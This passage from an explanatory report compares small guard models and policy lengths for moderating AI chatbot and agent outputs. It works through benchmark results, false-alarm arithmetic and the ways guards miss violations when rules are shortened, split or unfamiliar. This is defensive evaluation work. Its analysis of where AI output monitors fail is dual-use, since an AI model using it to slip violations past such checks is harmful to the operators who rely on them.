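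Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, which were trained on general harms, both had an accuracy of about 42% and an F1 of about 59.5, almost exactly what a guard would get by flagging everything. Wen and colleagues conclude that detecting harm and checking compliance are separate abilities. But GuardReasoner-8B, which was also trained on general harms and writes out its reasoning, had an F1 of 77.6 when Li and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. Some guards trained on general harms can therefore apply new rules, but an operator can't assume that a particular one will.

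However, PolicyGuard-4B has lower recall than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. If 42% of the test items are violations, as in the benchmark as a whole, the published accuracy and F1 imply that PolicyGuard-4B catches about 82% of violations and Llama about 89%. Llama also wrongly flags more acceptable logs, about 8% compared with 4% or fewer for PolicyGuard-4B. Lowering PolicyGuard-4B's threshold for flagging a log might therefore let it catch more violations. Wen and colleagues reviewed PolicyGuard-4B's errors and found that 90% were missed violations, often of rules that apply only under certain conditions.

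The team also had PolicyGuard-4B check an agent's actions before the agent carried them out. It blocked 72% of the actions that would have broken a rule. The agent completed 16.3% of tasks without a violation, up from 10.2%, so most attempts still failed or broke a rule.

The accuracy figures also depend on labels that came mostly from another language model, gpt-oss-120B. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the original labels on 89.8% of them. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy is about the same, so part of its apparent success could come from learning gpt-oss-120B's labelling patterns, which the general models had no chance to learn.

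### Reasoning about rules without writing it out

Na expected written reasoning to help with rules that take several steps to apply, but generating that text takes time. LPG, the 4-billion-parameter guard that Li and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B, uses ten hidden reasoning steps instead, much as REALGUARD does.

At each step, LPG computes its next input directly from its internal state:

**next input = Proj(h)**

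Here h is the list of numbers in the model's last layer at the current position, and Proj is a small trained network that converts h into the form of an input token. The model repeats this step four times to infer what the user is trying to do, then six times to identify the relevant rules. After these steps, it writes its first words, a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

This design doesn't guarantee that the hidden steps contain useful reasoning, so the training has to encourage it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first writes an explanation for each training example. Training then pushes LPG's internal state just before the verdict towards the state the model reaches after processing the full written explanation. Without this part of the training, accuracy on GuardSet-X dropped by nearly 20 points. Training also requires LPG to reconstruct short summaries of the user's intent and the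 relevant rules from its hidden steps.

Li and colleagues measured how much the hidden steps help on the altered version of DynaBench. They had shuffled the rules in some items and deleted the rules that had been violated from others, so guards that ignore the policy lose points.

| Version of the guard | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.1% | not given |
| Ten hidden steps (LPG) | 72.2% | 0.87 s |
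| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4.2 s |

Written reasoning added five points, and the hidden steps added four in about a fifth of the time. This supports Na's expectation that reasoning helps more with applying rules than with recognising general harms.

On the original DynaBench, LPG had higher accuracy than DynaGuard-4B (73.9% against 71.8%) but a lower F1 (61.3 against 69.9). Those figures imply that DynaGuard-4B caught about 1.6 times as many violations and raised more false alarms. An operator who cares most about missed violations might well prefer DynaGuard-4B, although its results fell more than LPG's when Li and colleagues altered the test.

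AdaGuard, from the bank Capital One, takes a user's message and a list of rules and gives a verdict on each rule. In its automatic mode, it first predicts whether a rule is easy or hard to apply, and writes out its reasoning only if it predicts a hard one. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, trained it from a small Gemma 4 model that they describe as having 4 billion parameters.

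The developers trained the guard by trial and error to choose whether to reason about each rule, scoring each attempt. Whenever it reasoned, they also ran it on the same rule without reasoning. The guard scored highest if reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict, and lower if the verdict would have been right anyway. It lost the most points if reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. After this training, it reasoned about roughly a third of the rules in the test.

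AdaGuard had an F1 of 88.2 in automatic mode on its developers' test of custom policies, compared with 88.8 for a general Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. But on this measure, a guard gets credit for flagging a message that breaks any rule on the list, even if it picks the wrong rule. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each rule separately, AdaGuard's F1 was 80.1, up from 74.8 before training. It was about 90 on the easy rules and 63.5 on the hard ones. They give no such breakdown for the 26-billion-parameter model, so its advantage on the hard rules could be larger than the overall gap of 0.6 points.

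The choice of base model also mattered. The same training raised the rule-by-rule score of a different 4-billion-parameter model, Nemotron Nano, from 26.8 to 64.5, which was still ten points below the small Gemma model's score before training.

### How new the test rules were

An operator who writes a new rule needs to know how a guard handles rules unlike those in its training. PolicyGuard-4B's main result is weak evidence of this. Wen and colleagues kept the agent logs in the training and test sets separate, but they don't report separating the rules. The benchmark has only 2,195 rules, and each appears in an average of 27 pairs, so the guard had probably seen most of the test rules in training.

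In a second, more informative experiment, the team trained the guard on four kinds of website and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each kind. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the unfamiliar ones, a small drop. Each rule belongs to one kind of site, so the rules for the unfamiliar sites were technically new to the guard. But GPT-4o had drafted all the rules in much the same style, and some requirements, such as filling in mandatory fields before submitting a form, could apply to almost any site.

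LPG's best result, 96.9% on GuardSet-X, is even less useful as evidence about new rules, because LPG's training data included about 7,500 examples from GuardSet-X and 13,500 from DynaBench. On PolicyGuardBench, which LPG hadn't seen, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 77.85. That is the same as LPG's average on the other two benchmarks, so it may be a copying error. DynaGuard-4B, which also wasn't trained on PolicyGuardBench, scored 77.0, while GPT-4o scored 87.8. If the LPG figure is right, two small guards built for custom policies trailed a large general model by about ten points on rules from an unfamiliar setting. PolicyGuard-4B, which was trained on this benchmark, had almost the same F1 as GPT-4o.

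The rules in AdaGuard's test were new only in a narrow sense. Kazemi Rad and colleagues grouped about 130 categories of harm into 20 clusters of similar categories and reserved one category from each cluster for testing. The others were available for training, so a typical test rule was similar to some training rules. The final test covers 15 familiar subjects, such as fraud, self-harm and malware. The same automated process generated the rules for training and testing.

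Scores from older guards suggest that much of this test doesn't require reading the rules. WildGuard, which was trained on a fixed definition of harm, scored 77.5, only about two points below DynaGuard-8B. Llama Guard 3 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored above 70, although both did no better than chance on PolicyGuardBench. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their test rules don't come from real products and say the next step is to try rules that do.

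Chakrabarti and colleagues reserved some of CoPE's policies for testing, but these were variations on the policies it was trained on and covered the same seven subjects. The results show that CoPE can follow a stricter or looser definition of hate speech, but they don't show whether it could apply a rule on a new subject, such as a ban on medical advice. On Ethos, an outside hate-speech benchmark with a differently worded policy, CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84. Llama Guard 3 scored 83 and ShieldGemma 82, so CoPE's ability to follow different policies gave it almost no advantage there.

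### Small guards that keep users waiting

Two of the small guards are fast because they output very little. PolicyGuard-4B outputs only a label and takes 22.5 milliseconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. CoPE outputs a single token and takes less than 200 milliseconds on an A100, an older processor. Only PolicyGuard-4B's published time is clearly within Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds for 90% of its guard calls. Small differences in these timings mean little. For example, Wen and colleagues measured slower times for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model than for the 12-billion-parameter one.

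LPG took about 750 milliseconds on average over its two main tests, also on an A100. It was eleven times as fast as the version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning, but DynaGuard-4B was more than three times as fast as LPG, at 232 milliseconds.

AdaGuard is the clearest evidence that a small guard can be slow. The table gives its developers' measurements on four A100s, with F1 scores from their test of custom policies.

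| Guard and setting | F1 | Tokens written | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 116 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2 | 669 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.6 s |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 88.8 | 121 | 3.9 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 199 | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 86.6 | 570 | 22.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 1,600 | 63.0 s |

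Without reasoning, AdaGuard is somewhat faster than the 26-billion-parameter model but scores 2.2 points lower. Its automatic mode cuts that gap to 0.6 points but takes almost twice as long as the larger model. AdaGuard saves memory but may not save much computation per token, because the larger model is a mixture of experts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues describe the difference as one of memory and serving cost.

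More reasoning doesn't reliably improve detection. At its higher reasoning settings, gpt-oss-safeguard took three to eight times as long as at its lowest and never scored higher.

### How far training makes up for size

When the developer knows the rules in advance, specialised training can make up for most of the difference in size. The trained 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard beats the untrained 120-billion-parameter model by 11 points when several policies apply at once. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working directly from a written policy. An operator whose rules rarely change could therefore do well with a small guard if it can collect the examples. But each important change to the rules may require new labels and retraining, which custom policies are supposed to avoid.

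Training seems to make up for only part of a small guard's disadvantage on rules it wasn't trained on. The clearest evidence is the roughly ten-point gap between DynaGuard-4B and GPT-4o on PolicyGuardBench, but the two models also differ in training and design. A better experiment would train several sizes of one model the same way and test them on rules from an unrelated product. OpenAI's comparison comes closest, but its two guards use similar amounts of computation per token, and OpenAI doesn't say how closely the test policies resemble the training policies.

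The existing tests also don't show how well a small guard would check a chatbot's answers against custom rules, because AdaGuard's test consists of user messages and PolicyGuardBench consists of agents' actions. The rules in these tests are probably clearer than many that operators write. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept only policies that gave consistent answers, and left out rules that depend on the writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true. To apply a rule against "misleading claims about our prices", a guard would have to judge both intent and truth, and would need the current prices.

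## How far the written policy can be shortened

An operator can also keep the same guard and give it a shorter policy to process. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,400 in X's and 26,300 in Meta's. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so Meta's policy comes to about 35,000 tokens. A guard would have to process all of them with every message unless the software caches the policy.

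People who write policies for guards disagree about how much text a guard needs. Some argue that long instructions confuse a model, so a shorter policy can improve detection as well as cut costs. Others argue that the verdict on a difficult case depends on a definition or exception that a shorter policy is likely to omit. The disagreement is partly about which words to remove, because deleting an exception changes the rules in a way that deleting a repeated phrase does not.

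### The advice to use 400 to 600 tokens

The most specific advice comes from the user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. They say a policy works best at 400 to 600 tokens, or about 300 to 450 words, though the guard can still give reasonable output at about 10,000 tokens. For operators with rules on several subjects, they recommend compressing the policy for each subject to 300 to 600 tokens. They also found that putting more policies in the same prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

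OpenAI and ROOST attribute the 400-to-600 range to "early testing" but publish no scores or description of the tests. We therefore can't tell whether a 2,000-token policy lowers accuracy by half a point or ten points, or whether the extra errors are missed violations or false alarms. They present the range as a starting point for an operator's own experiments, and warn that a policy that is too short leaves out detail the guard needs.

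A policy of this length can still be detailed, because it covers only one subject. The guide's template has an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples. Its sample policy, on dangerous challenges for teenagers, reaches roughly 600 tokens before it finishes listing what it prohibits, so OpenAI evidently doesn't treat 600 tokens as a strict limit.

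Two of CoPE's developers, Willner and Chakrabarti, had earlier written in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024) that language models tend to "lose the plot" when instructions are long. Yet they advised operators to define every important term and to list what each category excludes as well as what it includes, even if people find the result repetitive. Without a list of protected groups, they explained, a model applying a hate-speech policy may overlook gender or add groups such as hobbyists. The first error leads to missed violations and the second to false alarms. They gave no scores, and their warning about long instructions concerned the general models of early 2024, so it may apply less to current ones.

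### Accuracy as a policy gains detail

In *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Spotify tested the effect of adding detail to the written policy. They worked with moderators to label 2,115 users' playlist requests as either acceptable or breaking one policy, such as those on hate, self-harm or sexual content. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, then had to choose the right category for each request.

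Palla and colleagues gave the model versions of the policies ranging from one-line descriptions to the full text. Average accuracy rose as the policies became more detailed, though the effect varied by category. They show the size of the gain only in a chart and don't report recall for each version.

This result is consistent with OpenAI's advice, because every version of the hate policy is well below the length OpenAI recommends for one subject. The shortest has about 40 words and the longest about 110, or roughly 150 tokens. The experiment suggests that a policy can be too short, but it can't show whether 5,000 tokens on one subject work better than 500. Accuracy rose with the longer versions even though the prompt contained the policies for every category, which made it several times as long as the hate policy alone.

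The versions also differ in what they prohibit. The 40-word hate policy mentions only incitement to violence or hatred, while the full one also lists dehumanising statements, slurs, and praise for hate groups. If the moderators labelled requests by the full rules, a model with the short version was judged partly on rules it hadn't been given, such as the one against slurs. An operator who deletes such a rule to shorten a policy creates the same problem.

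Longer versions of a policy also don't always include everything in the shorter ones. In the hate policy, for example, slurs appear in the second-shortest version, are missing from the next two and appear again in the full one. Changes like this may help explain why results for individual categories varied.

### Adverts judged with and without the experts' rules

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, kept the model fixed and changed only the policy. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the advertising company Taboola, and are not the team behind TRACE. They mainly aimed to test a system that searches the web and drafts a policy from a one-sentence description.

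In the advert test, GPT-4o judged whether an advert's text and image complied with Taboola's policy, which has a section for each kind of problem. The team replaced one section at a time and left the others in place, so even the "no section" condition included rules on other subjects. In each cell below, the left score is for a single answer and the right score is for a majority vote of ten answers.

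| Section on the tested subject | Finance claims | Exploitative | Misrepresentative | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No section | 0.500 / 0.509 | 0.793 / 0.782 | 0.714 / 0.727 | 0.714 / 0.786 |
| One sentence | 0.553 / 0.544 | 0.839 / 0.885 | 0.701 / 0.701 | 0.679 / 0.786 |
| Experts' rules | 0.833 / 0.877 | 0.920 / 0.908 | 0.740 / 0.779 | 0.893 / 0.964 |
| Rules drafted from the web | 0.597 / 0.597 | 0.908 / 0.920 | 0.727 / 0.740 | 0.786 / 0.821 |
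| Web rules, summarised | 0.588 / 0.614 | 0.874 / 0.908 | 0.701 / 0.779 | 0.821 / 0.821 |

Wu, Liu and colleagues call these F1 scores, but they may be plain accuracy. Almost every score in a column is a fraction with the same denominator: 114 for finance claims, 87 for exploitative content, 77 for misrepresentation and 28 for offensive content. F1 scores normally wouldn't share a denominator, because the denominator depends partly on how many items the guard flags. Most likely, each score is the share of adverts the model judged correctly, and the denominator is the number of adverts in that test. If so, the scores don't separate missed violations from false alarms.

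On that reading, the model judged 95 of 114 finance adverts correctly with the experts' rules, 63 when one sentence replaced them, and 57 when the section was removed. The 32-advert gap between the experts' rules and the single sentence is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers explain that this section relies on the company's own compliance language and on fine distinctions between disclaimers, which web searches didn't recover either.

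The gap for exploitative adverts was much smaller. With single answers, the model classified 80 of 87 correctly using the experts' rules and 73 using one sentence. With voting, the numbers were 79 and 77. A capable model has already learned roughly what exploitative imagery looks like, so one sentence worked nearly as well as the experts' rules.

Even there, the sentence can't convey every rule. It describes exploitative adverts as shocking or unsafe imagery, "especially involving death, disasters, injuries, or sensitive groups". The experts' example rules allow coffins and funerals but ban pictures of marijuana leaves. A guard given only the sentence might well flag an advert showing a coffin and allow one showing a marijuana leaf.

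### Whether summarising the rules lowered scores

The researchers also shortened their web-drafted rules into a summary. They report that this lowered scores by 1 to 2 points on finance claims and misrepresentation, and suggest that the summary left out rare qualifiers that decide borderline cases. Scores fell only when the model gave a single answer. It then judged one fewer finance advert and two fewer misrepresentation adverts correctly than with the full rules. With majority voting, it judged two more finance adverts and three more misrepresentation adverts correctly with the summary than with the full rules.

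If the summary led to one or two fewer correct verdicts in a category with single answers but more with voting, the difference is probably noise. Exploitative content is the only category in which the summary did worse with both methods, by three adverts with single answers and one with voting. Across all 306 adverts, the summary led to five fewer correct verdicts with single answers and four more with voting.

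This doesn't show that an operator can safely summarise expert rules. The web-drafted rules on finance were more than 20 points behind the experts' rules, so they may have contained few useful distinctions for a summary to lose. The team didn't test a summary of the experts' policy, which is closer to what most operators would want to shorten.

In a second experiment, two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, classified texts from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which covers general harms. Their average F1 scores were 0.752 and 0.810 with only a short definition of each harm, and 0.792 and 0.831 with web-drafted policies. The extra rules made almost no difference to either model on sexual content, but they raised Llama's score on violence from 0.658 to 0.717. Both models did slightly worse with summaries of the harassment policy than with the full rules.

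Six random examples, three safe and three unsafe, worked less well than a definition. Average F1 with the examples was 0.707 for Llama and 0.741 for Qwen. Replacing definitions with random examples to save room in a prompt is therefore risky. Examples close to the line between acceptable and violating content, which OpenAI recommends, may be more useful.

### Bluesky: fewer false alarms, but uncertain recall

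Majumdar and colleagues tested longer policies on 4,000 Bluesky posts with text, images or both. They drew 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as needing moderation, 1,000 similar posts that it hadn't labelled, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Team members judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions.

The team divided the policy into three parts: label descriptions (242 words), general principles (1,574 words), and detailed rules on scope and exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the team had a language model draft much of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, the image classifier Bluesky uses. General models then judged the posts using the label descriptions alone, the label descriptions with either of the other parts, or the full policy.

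When the policy contained only the labels, the models flagged many more of the random posts than the human annotators did. These false alarms probably occurred because the models applied words such as "rude" broadly without exceptions to limit them. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1 by up to 25%. The principles alone also reduced flagging for most models, but less consistently.

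Majumdar and colleagues don't report recall for each version of the policy, so the higher F1 scores don't establish that detailed rules preserved recall. With the full policy, their four main models caught between 58% and 67% of the violations among the random posts.

Suppose 27 of 1,000 posts break the policy, about the share in the random sample.

| Invented example | Posts flagged | Violations caught | Recall | F1 |
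|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short policy | 80 | 20 | 74% | 0.37 |
| Detailed policy | 40 | 16 | 59% | 0.48 |

With the detailed policy, the guard flags half as often and its F1 rises by more than a quarter, but it misses 11 violations instead of 7. The published results don't show whether a detailed policy makes a guard miss more violations, as it does here, the same number, or fewer.

With the full policy, the four models caught 96 to 98% of the violations among posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The added detail can't have lowered recall on these posts by more than four points, because recall with a shorter policy couldn't have exceeded 100%. But these posts include many clear violations. Recall on the random posts was much lower, so the added detail could have lowered it by more.

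Another experiment suggests that some models catch more violations with less policy text. The team removed the principles and detailed rules, kept the labels, and added past moderation decisions as examples. Recall on randomly sampled posts rose from 67% to 92% for Google's Gemma 4 and from 58% to 88% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while precision fell for both. Gemini 3.5's recall stayed at 67%. The examples may have raised recall by themselves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shortening the policy. The random sample also has so few violations that Gemma 4's gain amounts to six or seven posts.

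A guardrail can flag fewer posts and still have higher recall. When the researchers replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in list of harms with Bluesky's labels and detailed rules, the share of random posts it flagged fell from 11.5% to 7.5%, but its recall rose from 42% to 50%. The built-in list covers different harms, so the gain mostly reflects a better match between the policy and the test.

### How much time and money the shorter policy saved

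Bluesky's full policy is about twelve times as long as the labels alone, but Gemma 4 was only about a fifth slower with it, processing 49 posts with text and images per minute instead of 61. Much of the time goes to processing images and generating output, which a shorter policy doesn't speed up.

The cost of using GPT-5.6 depended more on the kind of policy text than on its length. Judging all 4,000 posts cost about $17 with the labels alone and $17.69 with 1,574 words of principles added. Adding the 1,198 words of detailed rules instead raised the cost to $39.57, and the full policy cost $62.65. The researchers attribute the increases to longer prompts and more reasoning. Reasoning probably accounts for most of the difference, since the longer addition raised the cost so little.

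Gemini 3.5 cost $48.48 with the labels and detailed rules but $40.68 with the full policy, because it reasoned less when it had all the text. Operators of reasoning models therefore can't predict the saving by counting the words they cut. A guard that writes only a label won't have this problem, but prefix caching may already have removed most of the cost of its policy.

### Removing repetition

The safest words to remove are those that don't affect which content the policy allows. Palla and colleagues rewrote the same policy in different styles. A structured version with sections and bullet points had the highest accuracy, and a wordy version had the lowest. The wordy version replaced "incite violence or hatred" with a long phrase about the potential to provoke acts of violence or expressions of hatred. The extra words added no rules, so the drop in accuracy supports the argument for brevity.

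The concise version averaged 78.97% accuracy, compared with 78.90% for a version that changed only the punctuation, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the two versions led to different verdicts on some requests, and accuracy differed within categories.

Shorter wording can also change a rule by accident. The original hate policy protects people on the basis of "gender identity or expression", but the concise version mentions only gender identity. A guard applying the concise version literally could allow an attack on someone for how they dress. The researchers treated the versions as nearly identical in meaning, so such a change is easy to miss even in a careful rewrite.

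Text that adds no new rules can still be worth keeping. OpenAI recommends stating the required output format near the top of the policy and again before the examples. In the policy-construction study, section headings helped Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference to Qwen2.5 7B. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama handles long texts less well and so benefits more from a clear structure.

An operator can also remove text that gives the guard no usable test. One web-drafted rule, based on a news article about how sex offenders write, states that messages with sexual content often use fewer first-person pronouns and more second-person ones. A guard applying this rule might treat the word "you" as a warning sign, so deleting the rule would shorten the policy and possibly improve the verdicts.

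Wording may matter more for an operator who also chooses a small model. Palla and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to changes in style, though even the largest gave different results in some categories.

### Removing definitions and exceptions

Deleting a definition or an exception changes what the guard has to enforce. Suppose the operator of a ride-booking assistant writes this rule:

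"The assistant must not give medical advice. It may tell a rider to call an ambulance or go to hospital, but must never name a medicine or dose."

The table shows how two shorter versions change the verdict on two answers.

| Policy | "Call an ambulance now." | "Call an ambulance and take an aspirin." |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Allowed | Violation |
| "The assistant must not give medical advice." | Violation | Violation |
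| "The assistant must not give medical advice, except in an emergency." | Allowed | Allowed |

Deleting the whole exception causes a false alarm, which here could block an urgent message. Deleting only the exception's limit causes a missed violation. In both cases the guard correctly applies the text it received. A larger model wouldn't help, because it couldn't recover what the operator had removed.

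The Bluesky study has a real example of this problem. The detailed policy prohibits rude posts but allows crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a post rude when Qwen3.5, another general model, labelled it safe. In these cases, Gemma 4's explanations more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5's more often cited the exceptions. These explanations may not show what determined the verdicts, but they suggest that a guard may fail to apply an exception even when the policy includes it.

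Deleting the prohibitions themselves mainly causes guards to miss violations. Li and colleagues removed all the rules from a test of custom policies, which left three models with no basis for flagging anything, and the models classified nearly everything as safe. Their F1 scores fell from between 26.9 and 56.6 to below 6, although accuracy fell by only 12 to 20 points. The Bluesky result was different because those models still had a short, broad description of each prohibited category, and a vague prohibition can make a guard flag too much.

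A rule against a rare but serious violation may be worth keeping even if a guard goes months without using it. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on the 1,000 posts Bluesky had already labelled. Of the policy's 177 rules, 40% appeared in neither Gemma 4's quotations nor Qwen3.5's. But the posts came from only nine categories of harm, so a rule against buying weapons, for example, would have had little chance to appear.

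Chakrabarti and colleagues, who developed CoPE, write every policy in a standard format with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions, and borderline examples. The evidence from adverts suggests that such detail matters most where an operator's rules differ from common ideas of harm.

Some scoring methods could make deleting part of a policy look harmless. Kazemi Rad and colleagues grade a guard's reasoning partly on whether it identifies and applies the policy's exceptions. If the policy has no exceptions, the guard automatically gets full marks on that item. This is sensible when comparing guards that have the same policy. But if an operator used the score to compare a full policy with a shorter one, the score could rise just because the operator had deleted the exceptions.

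*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, uses a stricter measure. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and a guard gets credit only if it is correct under both. In the ride-booking example, a guard would have to allow "Call an ambulance now" under the full rule and flag it under the seven-word version, which omits the exception. Passing would show that the guard applies the exception when the policy includes it, but not that the operator can safely delete it.

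### Splitting one policy into several calls

An operator can keep every rule but split the policy into sections and check each message against each section separately. This shortens each prompt and avoids the loss of accuracy OpenAI reports when several policies share a prompt. It could help when a guard must judge an item under many policies, a task on which even gpt-oss-safeguard was fully correct less than half the time.

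But the total cost can rise, because the guard processes the message again in every call. Suppose a 5,000-token policy has ten equal sections and a message has 500 tokens.

| Tokens processed for one message | One call | Ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Policy cached | 500 | 5,000 |

Running the ten calls at the same time could keep the delay short, but it wouldn't reduce the total computation. Splitting the policy saves money only if the operator can skip most of the sections. A cheap classifier could choose the relevant ones, as in a cascade, but if it missed the right section, no guard would check the message against the rule it breaks.

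Each extra call can also add false alarms. If every call wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages and the errors are independent, ten calls together wrongly flag about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Real errors overlap, so the total would probably be lower. To bring it back to 1%, the operator would have to make each call flag fewer messages, which could cancel some of the gain in recall.

Majumdar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Shieldstral, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter guard model. They asked it ten questions about each post, one for each category of harm, and counted the post as violating if any score reached 0.5. Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations among the random posts but flagged 34% of all the posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. A general Mistral model caught 88% and flagged about 10%. The ten questions, Shieldstral's training or its threshold may have contributed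 to the false alarms. Each call contained the full policy, so this experiment doesn't show how shorter prompts would affect the results.

Gemma 4's higher recall with examples may have a similar cause. Its prompts were too long for one call, so the researchers split the categories into three groups and flagged a post if any of the three calls flagged it. Splitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 had a similar gain and the researchers describe splitting only for openly available models.

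Dividing the policy can also change its rules. If the ban on medical advice is in one section and the permission to recommend an ambulance is in another, a guard call that includes only the ban will flag a message recommending an ambulance. OpenAI advises operators to state which policy takes priority when two conflict, but a guard can't apply that instruction if it receives only one of them. The operator has to repeat shared definitions and exceptions in every section that depends on them, which makes the sections longer again.

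## What a small loss of accuracy means across millions of outputs

Using a smaller guard model or a shorter policy often lowers test scores by only a few points. How much those points matter depends on how many outputs the guard checks and how many of them break the policy. Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break the policy. A guard with 95% recall misses 5,000 of these a day. A cheaper guard with 92% recall misses 8,000, or 60% more. Over a year, the cheaper guard misses about 1.1 million more violations.

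The same change looks small in test scores. On a benchmark where half the items are violations and both guards have a 1% false-positive rate, F1 falls only from 96.9 to 95.3. F1 depends mainly on how many violations a guard catches, and the cheaper guard catches only 3% fewer.

The 60% figure can also mislead, because it depends on the guard's original recall. A drop in recall from 99% to 96% lets 3,000 more violations through each day, and so does a drop from 60% to 57%. But the first drop quadruples the number of misses, while the second raises it by less than 8%.

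### How false alarms turn into misses

With a false-positive rate of 1%, either guard also flags 999,000 of the 99.9 million acceptable outputs. The share of flags that are correct follows from the prevalence, written here as π:

**precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)**

At 95% recall, the guard flags 1,094,000 outputs a day, of which 95,000 are violations. Its precision is therefore about 8.7%, meaning roughly 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. If people spent 30 seconds reviewing each flag, the service would need about 1,140 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the guard blocked flagged outputs automatically, it would withhold almost a million acceptable answers a day.

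Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall does. In a fraud detection example with the same prevalence of 0.1%, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a defence stopping 90% of attacks and passing 99.9% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%.

An operator who gets too many false alarms will probably raise the threshold for flagging an output, and the guard will then miss more violations. A cheap guard that matches an expensive one's recall in a test but raises more false alarms can therefore miss more violations in use, as in this invented example.

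| Guard and setting | Recall | Acceptable outputs flagged per day | Violations missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive guard | 95% | 999,000 | 5,000 |
| Cheap guard at the same recall | 95% | 1,998,000 | 5,000 |
| Cheap guard with a higher threshold | 92% | 999,000 | 8,000 |

The effect can be much larger than three points. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a text is. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, 90.9% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts. The team also used a threshold of about 0.04 to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless. In a trial, that setting missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but it left about 39% of all prompts for people to check. The two results come from different samples. Perspective also wasn't designed for chatbot prompts, so a modern guard would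 probably lose less recall.

Operators face pressure to reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users and plans to reduce the effect on them.

Some services limit flags to far less than 1% of traffic. Anthropic's latest cascade refuses about 0.05%. At that rate, a guard in the example would flag 50,000 outputs a day and catch at most half of the 100,000 violations, even if it made no false alarms. Anthropic's guards target a narrow set of dangerous uses, which presumably make up much less than 0.1% of traffic. An operator with a broader policy would miss a large share of violations under the same limit.

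### Benchmarks with too many violations

Most guard benchmarks contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary traffic does. *SafeRoute* (2025) lists how many safe and harmful items several of them contain. The table shows what the two guards in the example would score with those counts, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% throughout.

| Test or traffic | Violating items | Precision at 95% recall | F1 at 95% recall | F1 at 92% recall |
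|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's prompts | 44% | 98.7% | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 31% | 97.7% | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 87.9% | 91.3 | 89.7 |
| The service in the example | 0.1% | 8.7% | 15.9 | 15.4 |

Harmful content makes up 45% of HarmBench, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine sources into a benchmark of 32,460 items that also balances safe and unsafe content. Researchers have good reason to include so many violations, because a random sample of 5,000 outputs from the service in the example would contain about five, far too few to measure recall.

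ToxicChat is an exception because Lin and colleagues wanted it to match the share of toxic prompts in real use. They sampled messages to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023, and 7.1% of the final 10,166 were toxic. That figure covers anonymous users of one experimental chatbot, and it counts prompts, not answers. A chatbot that refuses most toxic requests produces far fewer violating answers than it receives violating prompts. Even within one product, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate on both could therefore have a precision of 88% on prompts and 9% on answers.

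Even on a benchmark adjusted to a realistic prevalence, F1 wouldn't be a good measure of missed violations, because when violations are rare it depends mostly on how well a guard avoids false alarms. Suppose another guard catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs. On the traffic in the example, its F1 would be 23.5, compared with 15.9 for the guard with 95% recall, even though it would miss four times as many violations.

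Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful because an operator can combine them with the share of its own outputs that are harmful or non-compliant to calculate precision, the share of flagged outputs that are correctly flagged. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for finding false citations, does this for one general model. If 2% of citations are false, only 4% of the citations the model flags would actually be false.

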